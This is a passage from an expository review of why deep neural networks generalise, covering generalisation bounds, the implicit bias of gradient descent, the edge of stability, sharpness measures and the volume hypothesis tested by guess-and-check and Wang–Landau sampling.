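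Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that learned to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different sizes in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on random test points, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, it misclassified all of them.

They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in such cases. The description-length bound is too, because the linear classifier's weights include noise from every training example, and no short description can reproduce that noise. This shows that a short description is enough for good generalisation but not necessary, which is consistent with the useful bounds for real networks.

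Setting all the noise weights to zero produces a classifier with a short description, a good bound and a small test error. But according to Nagarajan and Kolter, this does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The objection also applies to bounds for compressed networks. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that some newer bounds for large language models do not depend on this kind of compression.

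*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) bounds the error of the original classifier through a simpler substitute tied to it, such as one with the noise removed, for which uniform convergence works. This makes uniform convergence useful even where a direct bound fails. The argument still has to account for the difference between the original and its substitute, and it requires knowing which part of a trained network counts as noise.

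### Bounds built from learned features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure complexity by the features a network has learned. Each trained network gets its own bound, as in the description-length approach. Leaving out constants and some technical terms, the gap for a fully connected network is at most about

√( (1/n) Σ (width of layer + width of previous layer) × (effective dimension of the previous layer's activations) )

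The sum runs over the layers. A layer's effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary enough to matter. If the activations of a layer with 4,096 neurons vary mainly in 12 directions, the layer contributes much less to the sum than its size would suggest.

Li and Xu calculated the total, which they call the Riemannian dimension, for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with a standard estimate of the VC dimension.

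| Network | Weights | Generalisation gap | VC dimension | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 7.5 points | 67 million | 8.8 million |
| ResNet-32 | 463,000 | 7.0 points | 193 million | 10.0 million |
| ResNet-56 | 851,000 | 6.4 points | 651 million | 5.2 million |
| ResNet-110 | 1,724,000 | 5.8 points | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million |

The larger networks generalised better. Their VC dimension rose as the generalisation gap shrank, while their Riemannian dimension mostly fell with the gap. The Riemannian dimension tracked the gap less closely in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. It fell steadily from 64 million to 48 million as these networks became wider, but the gap stayed at around 2 percentage points with no clear trend.

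The numbers are also still too large for a useful guarantee. With 50,000 training images, a value of 2.6 million gives √(2,600,000 / 50,000), or about 7, before any constants. In the largest ResNet, the effective dimension was zero in most of the layers that Li and Xu list. The network classified nearly all its training images correctly, so those layers must carry information, and a zero only means that no direction passed the threshold for counting.

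There is also a theoretical gap, because the bound proved without extra conditions depends partly on how features vary across all possible images, which nobody can observe. Calculating the bound from the training images alone requires a further assumption about the features. Whether simpler properties of the features would guarantee that assumption is left as an open problem.

Even so, this approach comes closer to how networks work than counting the bits in a file does. It leads to the more specific question of why gradient descent produces activations that vary in so few directions.

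### What the linear examples leave out

Wilson lists three properties that remain relatively distinctive of neural networks, though none is unique to them. The first is representation learning. A polynomial combines fixed functions, the powers of x, and training only sets their coefficients. A neural network also learns the functions it combines. For example, a network trained to predict the angle at which a face is turned can learn to give similar activations to different faces at the same angle. It can then predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on faces at very different angles, whereas a method that compares pixels would need examples close to 60.

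The second is that one kind of network works on many kinds of data. A language model trained to complete text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series without further training. The third is mode connectivity. When researchers train the same architecture twice from different random starts, they can often find a curved path between the two sets of weights along which the loss stays close to zero. The networks along the path give different predictions on new examples, so they compute different functions.

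The linear model shows that fitting noise need not ruin predictions, but its features are fixed before training starts, so it cannot explain how networks learn features such as wheel detectors and curve detectors. A general preference for simplicity also does not explain why the three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 differed so much in test accuracy. To explain that, a theory has to specify which solutions count as simple for each network.

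### Which measure training reduces

In the linear model, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero is known to end at the minimum-norm solution that fits the data. For deep networks, every proposed explanation of which fitting solution training reaches has problems.

The size of the weights and their distance from their starting values both grow with the training set. Training may still keep either quantity as small as it can, since fitting more examples may need larger weights, but neither can explain on its own why test error falls as the training set grows. Flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the measured flatness without changing the function. Compressed size avoids this problem in principle, but in practice it depends on how good the compression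 method is.

Li and Xu found that, after a brief early phase, the Riemannian dimension fell by orders of magnitude during training with SGD and momentum. They take this as evidence that the optimiser favours solutions with low Riemannian dimension. But the dimension could also fall as a side effect of something else that training favours. A better test would be to change the training recipe so that the dimension stays high while the network still fits its training data, and then check whether test error rises.

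Training also may not minimise any measure of the whole function's complexity. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training examples. New examples would almost never fall where these irregularities matter. Any complexity measure that counts them would therefore be high, even if the network generalises well.

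## The preference that gradient descent adds

Suppose a linear model with two weights and no bias is trained on a single example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Its prediction is w₁ + 2w₂, so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit the example exactly, as do infinitely many others. The loss is zero for all of them, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

Gradient descent still ends at a particular solution. The slope for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so every step changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. From (0, 0), the weights move in a straight line to (1, 2) and stop. This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In larger linear models, too, every step is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution.

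An update rule that used only the sign of each slope would change both weights equally and end at about (1.67, 1.67). For a new example with inputs (1, 0), it would predict 1.67, whereas gradient descent would predict 1. The starting point also matters. If training starts at (5, 0), the loss is already zero and the weights never change. The implicit bias of gradient descent is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the update rule, and not from the loss or the architecture.

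### The direction of largest margin

Classifiers trained with the usual loss never reach a final set of weights. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so the weights keep growing during training. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction the weights approach. Their theorem covers two-class problems that some linear classifier can solve without error. If the learning rate is small enough, then from any starting weights

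w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of steps, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the shortest that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Its direction has the largest margin, meaning the boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Take two training points, (1, 0) and (2, 3), both in the positive class, and a boundary that has to pass through the origin. With the exponential loss, which Soudry and colleagues use to explain the result, the total loss is

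e^(−w₁) + e^(−(2w₁ + 3w₂))

When both weights are zero, the two points affect the gradient equally. The first step therefore follows their sum, (3, 3), which lies along the diagonal. The boundary at right angles to the diagonal is 0.71 from the point (1, 0) and 3.54 from (2, 3). With weights in the direction (1, 0), the boundary is vertical, and the distances are 1 and 2. No boundary through the origin can be more than 1 away from (1, 0), so 1 is the largest possible margin.

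The table shows training from zero with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Angle from (1, 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 45° | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 30° | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 8° | 0.007 |
| 220,000 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 4° | 0.00005 |
| 4.9 billion | 20.0 | 0.7 | 2° | 0.000000002 |

The classifier classifies both training points correctly from the first step, but its predictions for other points change with further training. It puts the new point (1, −2) in the negative class after 10 steps and in the positive class after 1,500.

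The weights turn because each point's effect on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score rises. After 1,500 steps, (1, 0) affects the gradient more than a thousand times as much as (2, 3), so nearly every later step points towards (1, 0). In larger problems, the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, eventually determine the direction of the weights in the same way.

The loss falls roughly as 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest this helps explain why practitioners benefit from continuing to train after the training error reaches zero, sometimes even while the validation loss is rising. The slow convergence also means real training may not come close to the limit the theorem describes. ResNet-50 was trained for 600,000 steps, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is only about 13.

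The theorem covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases in which training changes one layer of a deep network. Simon and colleagues cite later proofs of convergence to maximum-margin solutions for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The result also depends on the update rule. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. Changing one weight at a time leads to a margin defined by the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

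A large margin does not guarantee good predictions, because gradient descent also moves towards the largest margin when a linear classifier fits random labels.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. It can compute only what a single layer could, but the extra layers change how it learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations that describe this learning when the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights have a convenient form.

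They split the training data into patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength, s, measures how strongly the two vary together. In a network with one hidden layer, let a be the weight from the pattern's inputs to the hidden neurons and b the weight from there to its outputs. The network has learned the pattern when ab = s. With very small steps, and time measured in suitable units,

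da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. If both start near zero, they grow slowly at first, speed up as they enlarge each other's slopes, and level off as ab approaches s. When a and b start equal, their product u grows according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong pattern by time 1.04 and half of the weak one by time 3.45. When it has learned 99% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 2.4% of the weak one. A single-layer network trained on the same data would follow du/dt = s − u and learn the same percentage of both patterns at any moment, so the extra layer makes the network learn the strong pattern first.

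This order can favour what examples have in common. Suppose each input represents one animal or plant, and the outputs are its properties. A property shared by 100 organisms forms a pattern ten times as strong as the pattern formed by a property of only one, because strength in this case grows with the square root of the number of examples. The network learns the shared property roughly ten times as fast and fits the individual exceptions later. Arpit and colleagues saw a similar order in their networks, which learned patterns before noise.

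Saxe and colleagues tested their solution on 32 items with 1,000 properties, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a non-linear network that used tanh. The researchers warn that the match with non-linear networks probably depends on the task. According to *Neural networks* (2023), later work showed that deep linear networks reproduce several features of how children's concepts develop, including broad distinctions that gradually divide into finer ones.

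In the case that Saxe and colleagues solved, a network with enough hidden neurons eventually learns every pattern, so the order in which it learns them affects the final function only if training stops early. A network with too few learns only the strongest patterns. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the preference for a few strong patterns, including small starting weights, more layers, smaller batches and weight decay.

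The strength of a pattern doesn't determine whether it is worth learning. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the link between hospital and diagnosis was strong but misleading, while the weak patterns in Feldman's rare groups can be worth learning.

### Lazy and rich training

The deep linear example depends on small starting weights. With large ones, a network can fit its training data while its features hardly change. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this lazy training, which it defines as training in which the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

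f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output for input x, θ is the list of weights, θ₀ is their starting values, and ∇f contains the slope of the output with respect to each weight. These slopes act as fixed features, and training only determines how they are combined. With a squared-error loss and small steps, the minimum-norm result applies again, so training reaches the weights closest to θ₀ that fit the training data. The network's output for a new image then depends on how similar the slopes for that image are to the slopes for the training images. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity.

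In rich training, the features change. The kind of training depends largely on how far the weights have to move to fit the data. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to copy the outputs of a network with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant. When the constant was 30, the unmultiplied output had to change by only 1/30 to raise the final output by 1, and the loss fell while the neurons' weights hardly moved. When the constant was 0.1, the unmultiplied output had to change by 10, and the neurons' weights grew and turned towards the directions used by the smaller network's three neurons.

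Width has a similar effect, because many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output. Scaling the last layer by 1/√width makes training lazy as the width goes to infinity, while scaling it by 1/width lets the features keep changing. μP extends the 1/width scaling to networks of any depth.

Lazy training is much easier to analyse. Given the architecture and the structure of the data, theorists can predict a lazy network's average test error quite accurately. But lazy training, like other models with fixed features, cannot account for the curve and wheel detectors in InceptionV1. Lazy networks also need more examples than rich ones on some tasks, such as those where the answer depends on only a few directions in a large input. There is some evidence that language models are close to lazy during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a new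 task. Fixed features would be less of a limitation there, since these models already have useful ones.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate adds another preference, which depends on how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Sharpness is this curvature in the direction where it is greatest. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss.

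The loss ½Sx², with a single weight x, has sharpness S. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η = 0.1 and S = 15, the factor is −0.5, and x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 as it settles at the minimum. If S = 21, the factor is −1.1, and x goes from 1 to −1.1 to 1.21 in ever larger swings. The threshold sharpness between the two cases is 2/η, which is 20 here.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. When it crossed that threshold, the weights began to swing back and forth and the loss rose in the short term but still fell over the long run. Sharpness then stayed at or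 just above 2/η. They call this regime the edge of stability and found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. When they lowered the learning rate during training, sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

The effect can be large. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying under the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps of gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, gradient descent finished in 329 steps.

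The swings reduce sharpness. Consider the loss ½yx², in which the second weight, y, sets the curvature for x. The slope for y is ½x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative, so each step lowers y. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1 and y = 21, the swings in x grow to about 1.8 over ten steps. By then, y has fallen to 19.9, just below the threshold, and the swings begin to shrink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, apply this idea to whole networks. For a swing of size x in the most curved direction, u, the gradient is approximately

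∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

Here L is the loss, and S is the sharpness at the centre of the swing. The middle term averages to zero because x is positive as often as negative. The last term does not, since x² is never negative, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The average path is therefore

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². Its value is whatever keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. The researchers derived this equation informally, but it predicted the smoothed path of several kinds of network accurately over long stretches of training.

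The result covers only full-batch training. With SGD, sharpness does not settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the settings, though larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower it. It is also unclear why sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues cite proofs for deep linear networks, but no numerical explanation for realistic ones.

Many researchers have hoped that this preference for flat (low-sharpness) solutions explains generalisation. If the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, a flat solution will still have a low loss on them, but a sharp one may not. The 2021 paper on the edge of stability claims only that training limits sharpness.

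### Training without random batches

Another popular explanation for generalisation is the randomness of SGD, which might move the weights out of sharp solutions. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training an 18-layer ResNet on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. They added changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

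| Training method | Passes through the data | Weight updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient is too large, which keeps training stable. The penalty comes from earlier mathematical work on what SGD does implicitly:

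loss + (η/4) × average over batches of ‖∇L_B‖²

Here ∇L_B is the gradient on one small batch. The penalty favours weights where the loss has a small gradient on each small batch as well as on the whole dataset. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty over fixed batches, so it added no randomness.

These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. The researchers then replaced these random changes with ten fixed variations of every image, which left no randomness after the choice of starting weights. The full-batch network reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

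Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement over the plain full-batch run came from longer and more stable training. But the last 1.8 percentage points came from the penalty, which imitates a preference of SGD, and from the higher learning rate it allowed. When Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to SGD, accuracy hardly changed, which fits the idea that SGD already has this preference. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful bias in the update rule.

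Even the plain full-batch network scored 75%, far above a lookup table's 10%. Much of its ability to generalise must come from something the two training methods share. Wilson's examples of networks with randomly guessed weights suggest that this shared factor need not be gradient descent.

### Whether flat solutions generalise better

A network can become sharper without computing anything different. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output 1 for an input of 1. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the sharpness of an exact solution is w₁² + w₂². The weights (1, 1) have a sharpness of 2 and the weights (10, 0.1) a sharpness of about 100, yet both compute the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this kind of rescaling can make a solution of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp. If flatness is instead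 defined as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss is low, every solution they considered is infinitely flat.

So sharpness alone cannot determine how well a function generalises. In the example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Both points give the same function, so this restriction does not rule that function out. The edge of stability may still restrict which functions training reaches, because some functions may be too sharp under every rescaling.

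Later measures avoid the problem by testing changes proportional to each weight's size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, checked whether such measures predict test error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if flatter networks always have lower error, about 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if flatter networks always have higher error.

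For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, errors on one test of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. Among versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did worse on sketches and other shifted images.

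The evidence on CIFAR-10 was more mixed. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, and kept those that got at most 1% of the training images wrong. Sharpness predicted test error well among ResNets trained with the same kind of image variation. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 by one measure of sharpness and −0.36 by another. Among the transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error, even when they were trained with the same kind of image variation.

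Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. A high learning rate tends to produce flatter solutions. It often improves generalisation when a ResNet is trained from random weights, but in fine-tuning it can damage features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset. Because the learning rate affects both flatness and generalisation, flat solutions may generalise well in some settings but not in others.

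Other work also counts against a general rule. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalisation in some cases, but in others some of the flattest networks generalised badly. Sometimes algorithms designed to reduce sharpness found solutions that generalised well even though equally flat solutions that generalised badly existed, so something besides flatness must have affected which solutions they found. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly.

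### How gradient steps build circuits

The equations for deep linear networks suggest how the parts of a circuit could grow together. In backpropagation, the slope for a neuron's incoming weights includes its outgoing weights as a factor, so the incoming weights don't change if the outgoing ones are all zero. Suppose a neuron happens to respond slightly to wheels and has a small positive weight to a later neuron that raises the score for "car". Training on photographs of cars then strengthens both the neuron's incoming weights from wheel features and its outgoing weight, and each increase makes the slope for the other larger.

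With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant during training in the simple linear model, so neither layer's weight can grow much without the other. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities for ReLU networks, but SGD preserves them only approximately.

Neurons also compete to learn each pattern, because the factor s − ab in the linear equations shrinks as the network learns it. Once some neurons account for wheels, little error remains to train other neurons on them. When the starting weights are less convenient, the equations have further terms that push different patterns towards different combinations of hidden neurons.

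This partly explains why training might build a wheel detector before it memorises individual cars. Many photographs push the wheel detector's weights in the same direction, while the details of a single car affect the gradient only through that car's photograph. This explanation depends on the network already being able to respond a little to wheels, which takes several layers of simpler features.

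Non-linear models support parts of this account. In rich training, groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data, as in the experiment with 200 neurons. Simon and colleagues also describe how the first-layer weights of trained networks are largest for the input directions that most affect the output. This rule holds only approximately, and theorists can only partly explain it. Theorists also have solvable models of attention, of networks that store associations, and of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

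Each of these models covers only some aspects of non-linear learning, and according to Simon and colleagues no unified framework has emerged. The exact solutions rely on simplifications such as uncorrelated inputs, very small steps or a single hidden layer. InceptionV1 has many layers, and its curve detectors take inputs from earlier curve detectors that are also changing during training. The equations for small models make it plausible that such circuits would form, but they do not predict which circuits will form, in which layers or in what order.

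## The preference built into the architecture

A program can train a small neural network without computing gradients by repeatedly picking all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) report that on very small training sets, this "guess and check" method produces networks about as accurate on new images as those trained by SGD.

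Guess and check treats all weight settings that fit the training data alike, so any tendency to generalise must come from the architecture, the data and the range from which the program draws the weights. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that the settings that generalise take up most of the space occupied by those that fit the training data. If this is right, almost any search would find a network that generalises, and the main advantage of gradient descent would be its speed.

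Some settings of a network's weights fit the training images but fail on new ones. Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. It could classify all its training images correctly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The hypothesis is that such settings are rare.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden ReLU neuron, and each of its three weights can be −1, 0 or 1. It computes a × ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and has 27 possible settings. In nine of them a is 0, and in two more both w₁ and w₂ are 0, so 11 settings give an output of zero for every input. The other 16 settings each give a different function.

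With a second hidden neuron of the same kind, there are 729 settings.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 137 |
| Each of the 16 functions that need one neuron | 22 |
| Each function that needs both neurons | 1 or 2 |

Either neuron can compute a one-neuron function, and there are 11 ways for the other to contribute nothing, so 22 settings of the weights produce that function. A function that needs both neurons has only two settings, which differ by swapping the neurons. Randomly chosen weights will therefore produce any particular one-neuron function at least 11 times as often as any particular two-neuron function.

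Complicated functions can still account for many of the settings in total, because there are so many such functions. In this example, they account for 240 of the 729. But each one is unlikely to match a given set of labels by chance, so a large enough training set rules out nearly all of them.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this unevenness in neural networks in 2019. They found that the probability of getting a function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex (described in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026). This tendency towards simpler functions is called simplicity bias. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, a function whose description was 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely.

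Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves approximately like Bayesian sampling. If so, the chance that training ends at a function depends only on how often random weights produce that function and how well it fits the data. Their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers. In 2025, they changed random networks so that small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer. This weakened the preference for simple functions, and the networks generalised less well.

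### Volume around a single solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, measures how much space surrounds a solution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give its basic rule. Let V(c) be the volume of the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c shrinks towards zero,

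V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the permitted loss falls.

Two loss functions, each with two weights, show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only at (0, 0), and the weight settings with a loss of at most c form a disc of area πc. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its solutions form a cross. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss of at most c have an area of 4√c(1 + ½ ln(1/c)). The table shows both areas as shares of that square.

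| Permitted loss, c | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The disc's area shrinks in proportion to the permitted loss c, so λ is 1. The cross's area shrinks roughly in proportion to √c, so λ is ½. When c falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the ratio of the cross's area to the disc's rises from 42 to about 10,000.

The second loss is for a network that multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output zero. Once one weight is zero, the other can take any value. Similarly, if a neuron in a larger network is silent because its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

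If the loss curves upwards in every direction around a solution, λ is half the number of weights. Redundant weights make λ smaller. Curvature alone does not determine λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has zero curvature in every direction at (0, 0), yet the volume of low-loss weights around that point still shrinks as the loss threshold falls. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a blog post on singular learning theory, concludes that broad, flat regions alone do not explain generalisation.

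Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes directly by measuring how far a trained network's weights could move in various directions before its outputs changed by more than a small amount. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance that random starting weights would land in this region at 1 in 10^(360,000,000).

They also trained two versions of a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. One version had an extra term in its loss that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted its training images but generalised worse, and it ended up with a smaller volume than the normal one. Its volume had been larger for much of training and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

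This supports the volume hypothesis, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. As they tightened the limit on changes to the outputs, the volume shrank about as fast as it would in a network with no redundant weights. Earlier measurements based on the loss had found that it shrank much more slowly. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from measuring changes in output instead of loss, or from counting weight settings far from zero less heavily.

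The volume around one network also does not show how much space good networks fill in total. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions can together take up more space than a few large ones. Testing the hypothesis requires sampling from all the settings that fit, or counting them.

### Guess and check

Guess and check provides such a sample. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight of LeNet at random between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 pictures from two classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

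The training sets had to be small because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with the number of pictures. A program that labels pictures by tossing a coin gets all of them right once in 65,536 tries for 16 pictures and once in 4.3 billion for 32. Real networks have different odds, but the number of guesses still grows exponentially.

Once a ReLU network classifies its training pictures correctly, scaling up a layer's weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction, as in a linear classifier. To compare guessing with SGD fairly, Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each network's weights to a standard size, calculated its loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk about the work, notes that SGD would have done much better without this grouping, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. The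 similar accuracy of guessing and SGD therefore depended on leaving out one difference between them, SGD's tendency to find solutions with a lower loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network, so its class scores are large too. As soon as SGD gets the training pictures right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so the weights almost stop moving and SGD has little chance to improve the solution.

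They repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks for each method and a training set of 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD classified an average of 83.6% of new pictures correctly, and guess and check 82.8%. With starting weights of the size engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve with this change, because the scale of the weights does not affect which class a ReLU network predicts.

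Peleg and Hein also trained some of the guessed networks with SGD. These networks already classified every training picture correctly, but training improved nearly all of them on new pictures. In this experiment, networks as good as those SGD finds must therefore take up only a small part of the space of solutions that fit the training pictures.

Even so, with only 16 training pictures, the guessed networks were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the ability to tell the two digits apart came from the architecture and the data. Gradient descent cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

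Changing the network's size helped separate the two influences. When Peleg and Hein made the network wider, SGD improved, while guess and check performed about the same and needed about as many guesses to find a fit. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks also improved with width, but Peleg and Hein show that this result depends on the method used to rescale the loss, and that another reasonable method reverses it.

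Adding layers made networks found by guess and check perform worse, while networks trained with SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Because both methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. Deep networks do well with plenty of data, so Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Their comparisons with guess and check used at most 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

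### Counting networks with larger training sets

With more data, random guesses rarely succeed, so researchers need another way to estimate the volumes. Physicists face the same problem when counting the arrangements of atoms that have a given energy, and they have developed methods that steer a random walk towards rare arrangements. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

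*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to several tasks, with training sets ranging from 40 data points to 2,500 images. The paper uses the physics term "entropy" for the logarithm of the volume. At low training loss, the settings that took up the most volume generally did at least as well as networks trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case it faded when the network was 1,000 neurons wide.

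These results support the volume hypothesis, while those of Peleg and Hein count against it. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, each split equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

They allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1, to make counting possible. Their basic network had one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights, so it had 2^75,958 possible settings. A second network had an extra convolutional layer, and a third had twice as many neurons in its hidden layer, which brought its total to 151,862 weights.

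They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with equal estimates for every combination.
2. Flip a few weights at random, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracies.
3. Move to the new network if the current estimates make its combination rarer than the old one. If they make it more common, move only some of the time. For example, if the new combination seems four times as common, move with a probability of one quarter.
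4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now is, which discourages further visits.
5. Repeat until the walk visits all combinations about equally often, then continue with smaller adjustments.

The sampler must penalise common combinations more to visit all combinations about equally often, so its final estimates show how common each one is. The number of networks with no training errors peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network picked at random from them would almost certainly score close to it.

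For the basic network on MNIST, this typical accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Full-batch gradient training on the same numbers of images reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table shows how many percentage points higher gradient training scored than a typical fitting network in each case.

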